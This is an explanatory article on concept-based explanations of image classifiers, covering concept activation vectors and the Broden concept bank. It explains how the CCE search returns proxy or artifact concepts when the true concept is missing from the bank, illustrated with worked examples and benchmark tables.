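# Proxy and artifact concepts in concept-based explanations

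## What is a concept bank, and how does a search of it explain a prediction?

Concept-based methods explain a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties a person can name, such as "snow", "stripes" or "blurriness". Older methods mostly produce a map of the pixels that mattered, which often doesn't show why a classifier made a mistake. In many concept-based methods, researchers list the concepts beforehand and attach a vector to each. They then search this list, called the concept bank, for the entries that best account for a prediction, so the search can only return concepts that are on the list. Most research on how these methods work and fail concerns image classifiers.

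Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals*, illustrate their version of the method with a photograph of a zebra that a classifier labels "African crocodile". According to the slides for their 2022 conference talk, *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, the classifier gave "African crocodile" a probability of 78%, and the search returned two concepts, *water* with a score of −0.79 and *field* with a score of 0.43. These scores mean that removing water from the picture or adding a field would make the classifier more likely to answer "zebra". A developer might suspect from this that the model learned to recognize zebras from photographs taken in grassland, and might collect pictures of zebras in other places.

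### Embeddings and concept activation vectors

To put a field into a picture, the method needs a numerical representation of "field", which it finds inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers, and at each layer it represents the image as a vector of numbers, called the image's embedding at that layer. Abid and colleagues mostly used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and took the embedding from the second-to-last layer. Each embedding there is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the last layer computes the class probabilities from that point's position.

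Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to locate a human concept in a network's embedding space. An analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. The network computes an embedding for every image. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of embeddings with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The images need not come from the model's training data, and the method does not change the model.

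Kim and colleagues used the CAV to measure sensitivity. If h(e) is the model's raw score for "zebra" at embedding e, and v is the CAV for stripes with length 1, then the sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇h(e) · v, which is how fast the zebra score rises as the embedding moves slightly in the striped direction. The share of zebra images with positive sensitivity summarises how the zebra score responds to stripes across the class.

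The same paper cautions that a linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of images, even random ones, so the existence of a CAV is not evidence that the network represents the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from chance. They also conceded that translating a network's internal space into human concepts may leave some of what happens there unexplained, and cannot cover every concept people have.

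### The bank, and the Broden collection

A concept bank is a set of such vectors, one for each named concept. Labelled images, called the probe dataset, define these vectors. For natural photographs, the images usually come from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) originally built Broden for *Network Dissection*, to find out whether single units in a network respond to recognisable things. They merged five existing image collections and made every label correspond to an English word. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on what one source calls a "left front cat leg" counts as *cat*, *leg* and *black*. Broden includes only labels with at least 10 images.

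The result contains 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A longer paper on the same project, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), gives a total of 1,197 classes, which is less than the sum of these categories, presumably because some words fall into more than one. Scene labels have 38 example images each on average, while object labels have 491.

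Bau and colleagues acknowledged that, with a fixed vocabulary, a unit scores badly if it responds to something people would recognise but Broden has no label for. Their evaluation gives some idea of the size of this effect. They asked human raters whether a given phrase described the image patches that most strongly activated a unit, using only units that people had already managed to describe. In the first layer of the network, where units respond to simple colours and patterns, raters accepted 37% of the labels chosen from Broden and 82% of the descriptions written by people. In the fifth layer, where objects and parts are more common, they accepted 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to the colour and texture concepts available in Broden. For one unit in the fourth layer, the procedure chose *crosswalk* where a person had written "horizontal lines", a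 small, early example of a listed concept appearing in place of a more accurate description.

Abid and colleagues adapted many of the concepts in their bank from Broden, but their bank is much smaller. It has 170 entries: objects (*mirror*, *person*), settings (*street*, *snow*), textures and materials (*stripes*, *metal*) and image qualities (*blurriness*, *greenness*). Many entries are household items, such as *ottoman*, *exhaust hood*, *footboard* and *chest of drawers*, but there is no *sky*. *Door frame* and *doorframe* are separate entries, each with its own vector.

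### The search, step by step

Abid and colleagues call their method Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations (CCE). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, and CCE describes that change in terms of concepts. The method starts from one image that the model gets wrong and its correct label.

The first stage happens once per model. For each of 170 concepts, Abid and colleagues gathered 100 images that show it and 100 that do not, computed the embeddings, and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate them. They then tested each classifier on held-out images and dropped every concept with an accuracy below 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5. This removed *mouse* (0.68) and *awning* (0.66), leaving 168 concepts. The threshold serves a similar purpose to the repeated training in the 2017 method, and is fairly lenient.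 *Flag* and *bag* stayed in at exactly 0.70, and *bed*, which matters later, at 0.77.

Each surviving concept i now has a vector cᵢ of length 1 and an offset φᵢ. Write b(x) for the embedding of image x. The quantity

dᵢ(x) = cᵢ · b(x) + φᵢ

is the signed distance of the image from the concept's boundary, or its margin. A positive margin means that the classifier detects the concept in the image.

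Margins for different concepts have different ranges, so a step of a given length might be a large change in *redness* but a small change in *snow*. To make steps comparable across concepts, Abid and colleagues scaled each vector by the largest margin Dᵢ observed among the images used to learn that concept. One unit of *redness* then equals the redness of the reddest of those images.

The search itself looks for a set of weights w, one per concept, that repairs the model's mistake when the weighted concepts are added to the embedding. With t for the last part of the network, which turns an embedding into class probabilities, and y for the correct label, it minimises

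CE(y, t(b(x) + Σᵢ wᵢDᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 3 when that probability is 5% and about 0.1 when it is 90%, so reducing it moves the model toward the correct prediction. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty tends to push small weights to zero, which keeps the list short enough for a person to read. The third term is the length of the weight vector, which discourages large weights. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

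Each weight must also stay within limits called validity constraints. If the concept's classifier already detects the concept in the image, the weight may not be positive, since it makes little sense to explain a mistake by the absence of something that is there. If the classifier does not detect it, the weight may not be negative. No addition may give a concept a larger margin than the largest one seen in its examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest margin for *snow* is 2 and that an image has a margin of −0.5. The weight on *snow* can then lie anywhere from 0 to (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and at 1.25 the altered embedding has the same margin as the snowiest example. The search minimises the objective by gradient descent and, after every step, resets any weight outside its limits to the nearest permitted value. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

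The constraints seem to help. Abid and colleagues trained a model on 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. For the mistakes they show, a simpler method that tries each concept alone, without the constraints, proposed both *water* and *bed*, including for one photograph that already contained water and one that already contained a bed. Adding the constraints lowered the score of the concept already in the picture. The evidence is a handful of illustrated cases, with no count over a larger set.

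The final weights are the scores. A positive score means adding the concept should make the correct answer more likely, and a negative score means removing it should. Under the default settings, *water* could receive its score of −0.79 only because the water classifier detected water in the zebra photograph.

These scores are easy to misread in two ways. "Adding snow" means moving the image's embedding along a vector, not editing the photograph, and a real photograph of the same animal in snow might well have a different embedding from the one this produces. The scores are also optimised jointly over the whole bank, so each concept's score depends on which others are available. The zebra picture's *field* score of 0.43 could change with a different list of concepts.

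### How well it works when the concept is in the bank

Checking such a search requires models whose faults are known in advance, so Abid and colleagues trained some. They used *MetaShift* (2022), Liang and Zou's collection of 12,868 sets of natural images from 410 classes, which includes animals sorted by what else is in the picture. From it they built 20 training sets, each with five classes (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant). In each training set, one class appeared only with one other thing. In one, for example, every dog was in snow. A model trained on these pictures can learn a spurious correlation, a link between the class and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but not in general. For each model, Abid and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its final layer, on 750 images.

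Both models learned the planted correlations, though not equally. The model trained on images of dogs only in snow classified 76% of images correctly with snow and 12% without it. The model trained on images of elephants only near buildings classified 82% correctly with buildings and 72% without them.

For each model they then took 50 misclassified images of the affected class without its usual companion, such as dogs with no snow around, and ran the search on each. The right answer is to add the missing companion. Their measure is precision@3, by which they mean the share of images for which the planted concept is among the three highest-ranked. (Elsewhere the term often means the share of the top three results that are correct, which could never exceed one third when there is a single correct answer.)

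Averaged over the 20 models, the search put the planted concept in its top three 95% of the time. Trying each concept separately gave 91%, so most of the success does not depend on the joint optimisation. Picking three of the 150 concepts at random gave 2%. The most useful comparison is with a control model, trained on the same kinds of animals in mixed surroundings with no planted correlation. With the same images, the search on the control model put the concept in its top three only 4% of the time. It did not name *snow* for the control model when given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, so the lack of snow in the photograph cannot alone explain why the search names *snow* for a model with the planted correlation.

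A few of the scenarios show how much the averages conceal.

| Class and planted concept | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it | Precision@3 | Precision@3, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, snow | 0.76 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| elephant, building | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 |
| dog, grass | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
| cat, cabinet | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| dog, horse | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
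| bird, water | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The control figure was zero in 17 of the 20 scenarios. The other three, in the last rows of the table, raise the average of the published control figures to about 0.07, above the mean of 0.04 that Abid and colleagues report. For birds, the search returned *water* for two thirds of the images, although the control model had no planted link between birds and water. The model may have learned an ordinary association, since many photographs of birds include water, or the search may favour *water* for some other reason. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

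The typical rank of the planted concept shows the same pattern. It was about 2 on the models with planted correlations, 32 on the control model and 83 for random choice. The concept therefore ranked well above the middle of the list even on the control model, where no correlation had been planted. The main result still holds because the gap between 0.95 and 0.04 is very large, but a moderately high rank is weak evidence that a model relies on a concept.

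Abid and colleagues counted the top three concepts partly because the rankings were noisy. The figures were lower when they counted only the top one or two, mostly because related concepts ranked higher. In the model with dogs and snow, for example, *muzzle* or *dog* sometimes ranked above *snow*. They also tried weaker correlations, in which only some of the training images contained the correlated concept, and the search still found it in most scenarios once the share reached about 20%. This makes the benchmark more realistic than its all-or-nothing design suggests. But the benchmark is also easy in one respect, because all 20 models share one embedding space and differ only in the last layer, which is linear like the concept classifiers.

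### The assumption that the bank contains the answer

In all 20 scenarios, the planted concept was among the 168 in the bank. The relevant concept was also in the bank when Abid and colleagues tested the search on medical images. They took a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays shot from the front, gave it X-rays shot from the side, and ran the search on 150 of its mistakes. *Lateral view* received the largest negative score in all 150. But it was in the bank only because they had added it, along with a few other clinical concepts, to 120 general ones from Broden. They already knew what was different about the images. Hospital staff who had not thought of the camera angle would have had no reason to add it, and the search could have scored only the other concepts.

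The objective does not detect such a gap, because the cross-entropy falls whenever some permitted combination of the available vectors moves the embedding towards the correct class, whether or not those vectors stand for what the model depends on. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) lists the same limitation for its own later method, which retrieves verbal descriptions from a bank. It adds that many concept-based approaches share the limitation and that building better banks is an active line of research. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) argues more generally that people should treat concept-based explanations as claims to audit and should not rely on them merely because they are readable.

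The **true concept** is the property that the model's prediction depends on, whether or not the bank contains it. For the model whose training images showed dogs only in snow, the true concept is *snow*.

A **proxy concept** is a concept in the bank that is given the importance of a true concept the bank lacks. When Abid and colleagues deleted *snow* from the bank and ran the search again, *mountain* ranked first, as a proxy for *snow*.

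A **hinting concept** is a proxy related in meaning to the true concept, so a person may infer the true concept from it. The word "hinting" comes from Abid and colleagues. For example, *mountain* is a reasonable hint at snow, and *sofa* would be a reasonable hint at *bed* if *bed* were missing from the bank.

An **artifact concept** is a proxy whose meaning has no useful relation to the true concept or the task. The standard example is *ashcan*, which came up as an explanation for errors on photographs of skin. The term does not refer to image artifacts such as blur or poor contrast, which are real features of a picture and can be true concepts.

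Whether a proxy counts as a hint depends partly on the reader. Someone who knows that the training photographs came from a ski resort can quickly infer *snow* from *mountain*, but someone who has only the list is much less likely to. The computation does not distinguish hints from artifacts, and it reports both as a name and a score, just as it reports a true concept.

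## Why does another concept score well when the true one is missing?

If CCE's bank has no vector for the true concept, a vector that points partly in the same direction can still correct the prediction. This proxy's score depends on the angles between vectors and their lengths in the embedding space.

### The score as a dot product

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a dog "cat". Call the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for "cat" the lead of the correct class. The lead is negative when the model makes this mistake, and the search has to make it positive. Let g be the gradient of the lead, which is the direction in embedding space in which the lead grows fastest. Adding concept i with weight wᵢ moves the embedding by wᵢDᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the concept's vector of length 1 and Dᵢ is its scale. To first order, meaning for steps small enough that the gradient barely changes, the lead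 grows by

wᵢ × Dᵢ × (cᵢ · g)

If the last layer is linear, as in the animal models that Abid and colleagues trained, the formula holds for steps of any size. Each class has its own weight vector, and g is the weight vector for "dog" minus the one for "cat". With more than one competing class, g is a weighted average of these differences, one for each competing class.

The formula does not use a concept's meaning, so renaming *mountain* to "entry 73" would not change its score. The sensitivity measure of Kim and colleagues is also a dot product, so it can give proxies high scores for the same reason.

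Write u for the vector of the true concept, again with length 1. For the dog-and-snow model, u is the vector for snow, and suppose for simplicity that g points exactly along it. Any other vector v of length 1 splits into a part along u and a part along some direction q at right angles to u:

v = (cos θ) u + (sin θ) q

Here θ is the angle between v and u. Only the part of a step that lies along u changes the lead, so a step along v has cos θ times the effect of an equal step along u. The concept has no effect when cos θ is 0 and is useful to the search whenever cos θ is positive.

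A concept with a negative cosine can also become a proxy, because subtracting its vector raises the lead. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) often found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as the colours of a single shape. The vector for *red* then also means "not blue and not green". If *red* were missing from the bank, a search could return *blue* with a negative score for a picture that contains blue.

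### A worked example

For illustration, suppose the lead is −1, g = 2u and every concept has a scale of 1. If the bank contained the true concept, each unit of weight on it would add 2 to the lead, so a weight of 0.5 would make the two classes tie.

If the true concept is deleted and a proxy whose cosine to u is 0.6 remains, each unit of weight adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the lead, so the proxy needs a weight of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The embedding still moves 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.5 along u, as before, but it also moves 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.67 at right angles to u, in a direction unrelated to the mistake. The proxy's direction accounts for only 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of u. The cross-entropy is the same as with the true concept, because both changes produce the same lead.

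The proxy also scores higher than the true concept would have, 0.83 against 0.5, because a weaker match needs more weight to achieve the same effect. A high score therefore does not mean that the match is close.

The penalties on the weights do favour the true concept, but only when it is available. With the default settings, a single weight of size w costs 0.11w, which comes to 0.055 for the true concept and 0.092 for the proxy. If only two classes matter, bringing them level lowers the cross-entropy from 1.31 to 0.69. The search saves 0.62 by using the proxy and pays 0.092 for it. (In practice it would not stop when the classes are level. It would continue until a further gain no longer covered the penalty, or until the weight reached its limit.)

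### Scale can favour the less similar concept

The score depends on scale as well as angle. The search compares the products Dᵢ(cᵢ · g), and each scale Dᵢ is the largest margin observed, so one extreme photograph can set it. Suppose one proxy has a cosine of 0.6 to u and a scale of 1.5, and another has a cosine of 0.3 and a scale of 4. Cosine times scale is 0.9 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the second achieves more per unit of weight although it resembles the true concept less.

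The table continues the invented example, with g = 2u and a lead of −1. Each row shows the result if the search used only that concept.

| Concept | Cosine to u | Scale | Gain in lead per unit of weight | Weight needed | Distance moved | Part of it at right angles to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Proxy, small scale | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
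| Proxy, medium scale | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Less similar proxy, large scale | 0.3 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 1.59 |

The less similar proxy moves the embedding more than three times as far as the true concept would, and almost all of that movement is irrelevant. It still has the lowest objective value because the penalties apply to the weights, not the distance. With these numbers, it would rank above the true concept even if both were in the bank.

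A comparison by Abid and colleagues suggests that scale matters in practice. The planted concept reached the top three for 91% of images when they tried each concept separately with a full step of its own scale, but for only 0.3% when they ranked concepts by the plain directional derivative, which has no scale. Abid and colleagues attribute the poor result to the derivative being a measure for whole classes rather than single images. The two procedures also differ in step size, but with a linear last layer this should have little influence on the ranking, which makes scale the likelier cause. Scale cannot be the only influence, since the planted concept rarely came near the top for the control model, where the same scales applied.

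### What the sparsity penalty does to partial matches

Several entries in a bank may each match part of the missing concept. The first penalty in the objective, the sum of the absolute weights, rises by the same amount for a unit of weight on any of them, so this penalty is smallest for a given match when all the weight is on the entry with the largest product. The second penalty, the length of the weight vector, falls when the weight is spread across entries, but its coefficient is ten times smaller.

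The balance has an exact solution when the lead is linear and the weights are below their limits. A second concept then receives weight only if its product is more than α/(α + β) of the largest one, which is 91% with the default settings. Above this threshold, small differences in product become large differences in score. With products of 1.2 and 1.15, a difference of about 4%, the first concept gets about twice the weight of the second. These figures hold at the true minimum of the objective, and gradient descent that stops early would separate the two concepts less.

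A list shortened in this way may omit useful clues. For example, a bank might lack *snow* but contain *mountain* and *whiteness*, which have equal scales, are orthogonal to each other, and have cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with the snow vector. Together they account for 0.36 + 0.25 = 61% of the snow vector's squared length, and a person who saw both names might well think of snow. But 0.5 is only 83% of 0.6, so the search returns *mountain* alone. *Whiteness* receives a score only if *mountain* reaches its limit before the search ends.

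### Why the validity constraints let proxies through

The validity constraints check each concept against the photograph, but they do not depend on whether the model uses the concept.

In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with no snow or mountains, the classifier for *mountain* correctly detects none, so the search is allowed to add *mountain*. The limit on the weight of an undetected concept is always above 1, and the example's weight of 0.83 is well within it. The constraint would block *mountain* only if the photograph already contained a mountain.

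Overlap between vectors can also loosen the constraints. If the vectors for *mountain* and snow point in similar directions, an embedding with little snow tends to have a low margin for *mountain* too, which raises the limit. Something similar can happen when the true concept is present and harmful. If blur causes the mistake but *blurriness* is not in the bank, the blur raises the margin of every concept whose vector overlaps with the direction for blur. The classifier for one of these concepts may then wrongly detect it in the photograph, and the search may "remove" it even though it was never there.

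### The same problem in regressions on concept labels

Some explanation methods use regression instead of searching an embedding space. They take images or texts with concept labels and fit a regression that predicts the model's output from those labels, so that each coefficient measures a concept's importance. If a relevant concept has no label, the coefficients of the labelled concepts that occur with it also reflect its importance. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

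Suppose the model's raw score for "dog" is

score = b₁ × mountain + b₂ × snow + other influences

where each label is 1 if the concept is in the image and 0 if it is not, and the other influences are unrelated to both. Snow has no label, so the regression can only use *mountain*. Let δ be the slope from a regression of snow on *mountain*. For labels of 0 and 1, δ is the share of mountain photographs that contain snow minus the share of other photographs that do. One can then write snow as a constant plus δ × mountain plus a remainder uncorrelated with *mountain*. Substituting this into the equation gives *mountain* a coefficient of

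b₁ + b₂ × δ

In another example with invented numbers, *mountain* has no effect on the score (b₁ = 0) and snow raises it by 2. Snow appears in 70% of the photographs with mountains and 20% of the others, so δ = 0.5. *Mountain*'s regression coefficient is then 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, even though editing a mountain into a photograph without adding snow would not change the score.

Collecting more images of the same kind does not remove the bias, because the estimate converges to 1. The bias can also hide a real effect. If mountains lowered the score by 1, the coefficient would be −1 + 1 = 0, and *mountain* would seem irrelevant. The bias disappears only if the missing concept has no effect or is uncorrelated with the labelled one.

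Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, describe this problem in explanations that estimate the causal effects of concepts, and propose adding variables to absorb the influence of unlabelled concepts. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point out that scoring concepts one at a time produces a form of the same bias even when every relevant concept is on the list, because each calculation omits all the others.

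Rane and colleagues measured how correlation between concepts affects the importance given to irrelevant ones, using simulated images whose generating process they controlled. They included many concepts that had no effect on the model's embeddings and raised the correlation between these and the concepts that did have an effect from 0 to 0.6. The importance given to the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12 under linear probes, which score each concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the embedding. It rose by a factor of at most 1.2 under their own method, which estimates all concepts together.

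A second experiment used a skin-cancer classifier and an artificial microscope lens pasted into images. The training images did not contain the lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Rane and colleagues tested the classifier on sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total importance, while their joint estimation method kept the score below 1% in the last two layers. Joint estimation is clearly better here, but it can only adjust for concepts that someone has listed and labelled.

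In regressions on labels, δ has the same role as the cosine in CCE, but it depends only on which labels occur together, while the cosine depends on how the network represents the images. CCE may therefore confuse two concepts whose vectors overlap even if their accurate labels are uncorrelated, which a regression will not do.

### Why concept vectors overlap

Two concept vectors may overlap because the concepts look alike, because they often occur together, or because many different directions would fit the classifier's examples. The cause affects how useful the resulting proxy is.

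#### Visual resemblance

An image classifier works from visible patterns, so snow and white sand may have similar embeddings even if no photograph contains both. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) makes a similar argument about handwritten digits. Each vector represents the change that turns one digit into another, and similar changes should have partly overlapping vectors. Resemblance is a helpful hint when things that look alike also belong together, as a sofa and a bed do. If they share only a texture or a colour, the high-scoring concept may be an artifact.

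Resemblance is hard to measure separately from co-occurrence. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the vectors for *sink* and *toilet* in a ResNet50, a larger relative of the classifier used for CCE. Both objects are usually smooth and white, but they also tend to be in the same room, so either fact could explain the similarity between their vectors.

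#### Co-occurrence

Beards and neckties look nothing alike, but both are common in photographs of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors for 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Attributes that often appeared together, such as *smiling* and *high cheekbones*, had similar vectors, while attributes that seldom did, such as *mustache* and *makeup*, had vectors pointing in opposite directions. A high score for neckties is therefore often a useful hint, because a person who knows what usually appears with neckties can use that to infer the missing concept.

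To vary co-occurrence, Nicolson and colleagues generated three versions of a collection of pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained a model on each. In the first version, colour and shape were independent, and the vectors for *red* and *triangle* showed no positive association. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangles occurred only together, and the similarity was close to that between repeated estimates of the same concept.

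They then tested the second model on the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. *Red* received a high sensitivity score along with *stripes* and *triangle*, though it had not in the first model. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the second model used redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because if every red shape is a triangle, redness is evidence for a triangle, and a model could give it some weight without making mistakes.

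In that experiment, red and triangles were associated in the model's training data, so the network had learned to represent them in similar ways. Co-occurrence in the images that define the concepts can have the same effect, even if the network represents the two properties separately. If most of the example photographs for *mountain* contain snow and few of the contrasting ones do, a classifier can separate the two groups partly by detecting snow, and the resulting *mountain* vector then partly represents snow.

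#### The freedom of a linear classifier

In a space with many dimensions, a few hundred examples leave the direction of a concept vector largely undetermined. Abid and colleagues used 200 images per concept in a space of 512 dimensions. Unless the points are specially arranged, a flat boundary can separate 200 points in such a space however they are labeled. The vector can also change along at least 512 − 200 = 312 independent directions without changing its result on any of the examples. Success on the examples therefore doesn't show that the vector represents its label, and accuracy on new images shows only that it detects something that usually comes with the label.

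Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a classifier can recognize an object without being trained on any examples of it. For each of 148 kinds of object from Broden, they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly. For *horse*, they then collected 50 images without a horse that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with these in place of the horse images. They did the same for the other objects. On new images, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, and the second classifiers, which had never been given an example of the object, were right 74% of the time.

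The average cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.62. Some of this similarity comes from the design, because the second classifier learned from images that the first had already classified as positive, and both used the same negative examples. The accuracy figures are more informative. The average of 74% is above the 70% that Abid and colleagues required to admit a concept to their bank, although the comparison is rough because the networks and layers differ.

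Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images that strongly matched the vectors, and the image for *car* included road and vegetation. For *building*, the classifier often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. A search with a bank of these vectors could return *car* when the model relies on roads, and a person might still guess the connection. But a person couldn't tell from a vector's name that it depends on something in the corners of the picture.

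Even with plenty of examples, a classifier's vector can point away from the concept, because a linear classifier looks for the direction that best separates the groups. If the two groups have average embeddings μ₊ and μ₋ and their embeddings scatter around those averages in the same way, the best separating direction is

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where the matrix Σ describes the scatter. The concept itself shifts embeddings along μ₊ − μ₋. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from directions in which embeddings vary for unrelated reasons. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, demonstrated this in two dimensions and then on networks with artificially inserted concepts, for which they could measure the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three sets of images, the simple difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's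 vector was, although the classifier separated the images better.

Computing a concept vector as a difference of averages does not solve the problem of co-occurrence, because the vector keeps everything that regularly accompanies the concept. Erogullari and colleagues computed their overlapping vectors for faces this way. In 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that, on their network, difference-of-averages vectors were very similar to those from ordinary classifiers, and the researchers could not tell the resulting visualisations apart.

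Erogullari and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap by adjusting the vectors until they were nearly at right angles. The adjusted vectors separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before, which again shows that good separation only weakly constrains a vector's direction. But a listed concept can still substitute for a missing one, because the missing concept's vector can overlap with any of the listed vectors even when those are at right angles to each other.

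Even a bank of meaningless vectors can account for part of a missing concept. On average, combinations of 168 random directions in 512 dimensions capture about a third (168/512) of the squared length of any given vector. The best single match typically has a cosine of only about 0.13, far below the 0.6 in the worked example, but some entry will still rank first.

A large enough set of random concepts can preserve all the information in a network's embeddings. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) considers models that convert a trained network's embeddings into concept scores and classify images from those scores. If the embeddings lie in a flat subspace and there are at least as many random "concepts" as that subspace has dimensions, the scores determine the embeddings exactly. A sufficiently flexible final classifier can therefore match the original network's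 performance even though the concept names are meaningless.

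## What does the search return when the true concept is deliberately removed?

In 2022 Abid and colleagues tested their search on concept banks that lacked the true concept. They reused the 20 animal classifiers with planted correlations. For each model, they removed the planted concept from the bank of 168 and ran the search again on 50 of the model's mistakes. For example, they removed *snow* for the model whose training images showed dogs only in snow.

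For each photograph, the search ranks the remaining 167 concepts. Abid and colleagues averaged each concept's rank over the 50 photographs and listed the five concepts with the best averages. They concluded that in almost all scenarios the search finds concepts "hinting" at the missing one. The table gives every list, along with each model's accuracy on photographs of the affected animal, 50 with the planted concept and 50 without it. The models with the largest drop in accuracy come first.

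| Class and deleted concept | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Five best-ranked concepts after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, snow | 0.76 | 0.12 | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| cat, keyboard | 0.96 | 0.46 | cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
| cat, mirror | 0.86 | 0.40 | inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |
| dog, water | 0.82 | 0.40 | muzzle, dog, sand, airplane, mountain |
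| dog, bed | 0.86 | 0.46 | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| dog, grass | 0.96 | 0.56 | horse, field, muzzle, bus, motorbike |
| bear, chair | 0.82 | 0.44 | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| bird, water | 0.78 | 0.42 | bird, airplane, coach, sand, mountain |
| dog, horse | 0.70 | 0.36 | cow, muzzle, motorbike, bicycle, grass |
| cat, computer | 1.00 | 0.68 | faucet, keyboard, cat, inside arm, microwave |
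| cat, bed | 0.84 | 0.54 | cat, pillow, inside arm, headboard, back pillow |
| cat, book | 0.90 | 0.64 | computer, cat, bookcase, oven, chest of drawers |
| cat, grass | 0.72 | 0.46 | tree, mouth, field, path, blind |
| dog, sand | 0.66 | 0.42 | water, airplane, horse, blueness, mountain |
| dog, fence | 0.74 | 0.52 | field, grass, coach, muzzle, dog |
| dog, car | 0.86 | 0.66 | bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
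| dog, chair | 0.74 | 0.54 | sofa, book, hand, bedclothes, dog |
| cat, cabinet | 0.80 | 0.62 | inside arm, microwave, chest of drawers, door frame, oven |
| bird, sand | 0.78 | 0.66 | water, airplane, bird, mountain, blind |
| elephant, building | 0.82 | 0.72 | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

### How strongly the models relied on the deleted concepts

On average, the models classified 82% of the photographs correctly when the planted concept was present and 50% when it was absent. This drop is only a rough measure of how much the models relied on the concept, because photographs without it may be harder for other reasons, and Abid and colleagues do not report the control model's accuracy on the same two sets. Small drops could also be chance, since each set has only 50 photographs. For example, the elephant model got 41 right with buildings and 36 without, although the results with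 the full bank suggest that it did rely on buildings to some extent.

Stronger reliance did not produce clearer lists. The snow model has the largest drop, but only one of its five concepts suggests snow. The car model's drop is less than a third as large, and four of its five concepts are vehicles or parts of vehicles.

### Could a reader name the missing concept?

Imagine a developer who sees only the class and the five names. For dogs with *bed* deleted, the list includes *bedclothes* and *headboard*, which belong to a bed and to little else, so the developer would probably name it. The list for cats with *bed* deleted works about as well. With *car* deleted, *bus*, *headlight*, *motorbike* and *coach* all suggest vehicles, and "car" would be an early guess. (*Coach* probably means a railway carriage. *OV-PARTS* (2023), a benchmark for labelling the parts of objects, uses two collections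 that also supplied labels to Broden, and it lists *coach* as a part of a train.)

The snow list is harder to interpret. *Mountain* comes first, but *car*, *minibike* and *headlight* are also on the list, so a developer who did not know the answer might well suspect roads or traffic. *Mountain* also appears in all four lists for water and sand, where it seems to indicate an open landscape, so it is not specific to snow. *Airplane* appears in the same four lists and may be a proxy for sky, which the bank also lacks.

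For bears with *chair* deleted, the search returned *food*, *candlestick*, *plate*, *lamp* and *fabric*. These names suggest a dining table, so a developer would identify the setting but not the correct object. That may be good enough in practice, because either answer would prompt the developer to collect pictures of bears away from dining rooms. The list for *mirror* is similar but weaker, because *bathtub* and *countertop* suggest a bathroom, where a mirror is one of several things the model might have learned.

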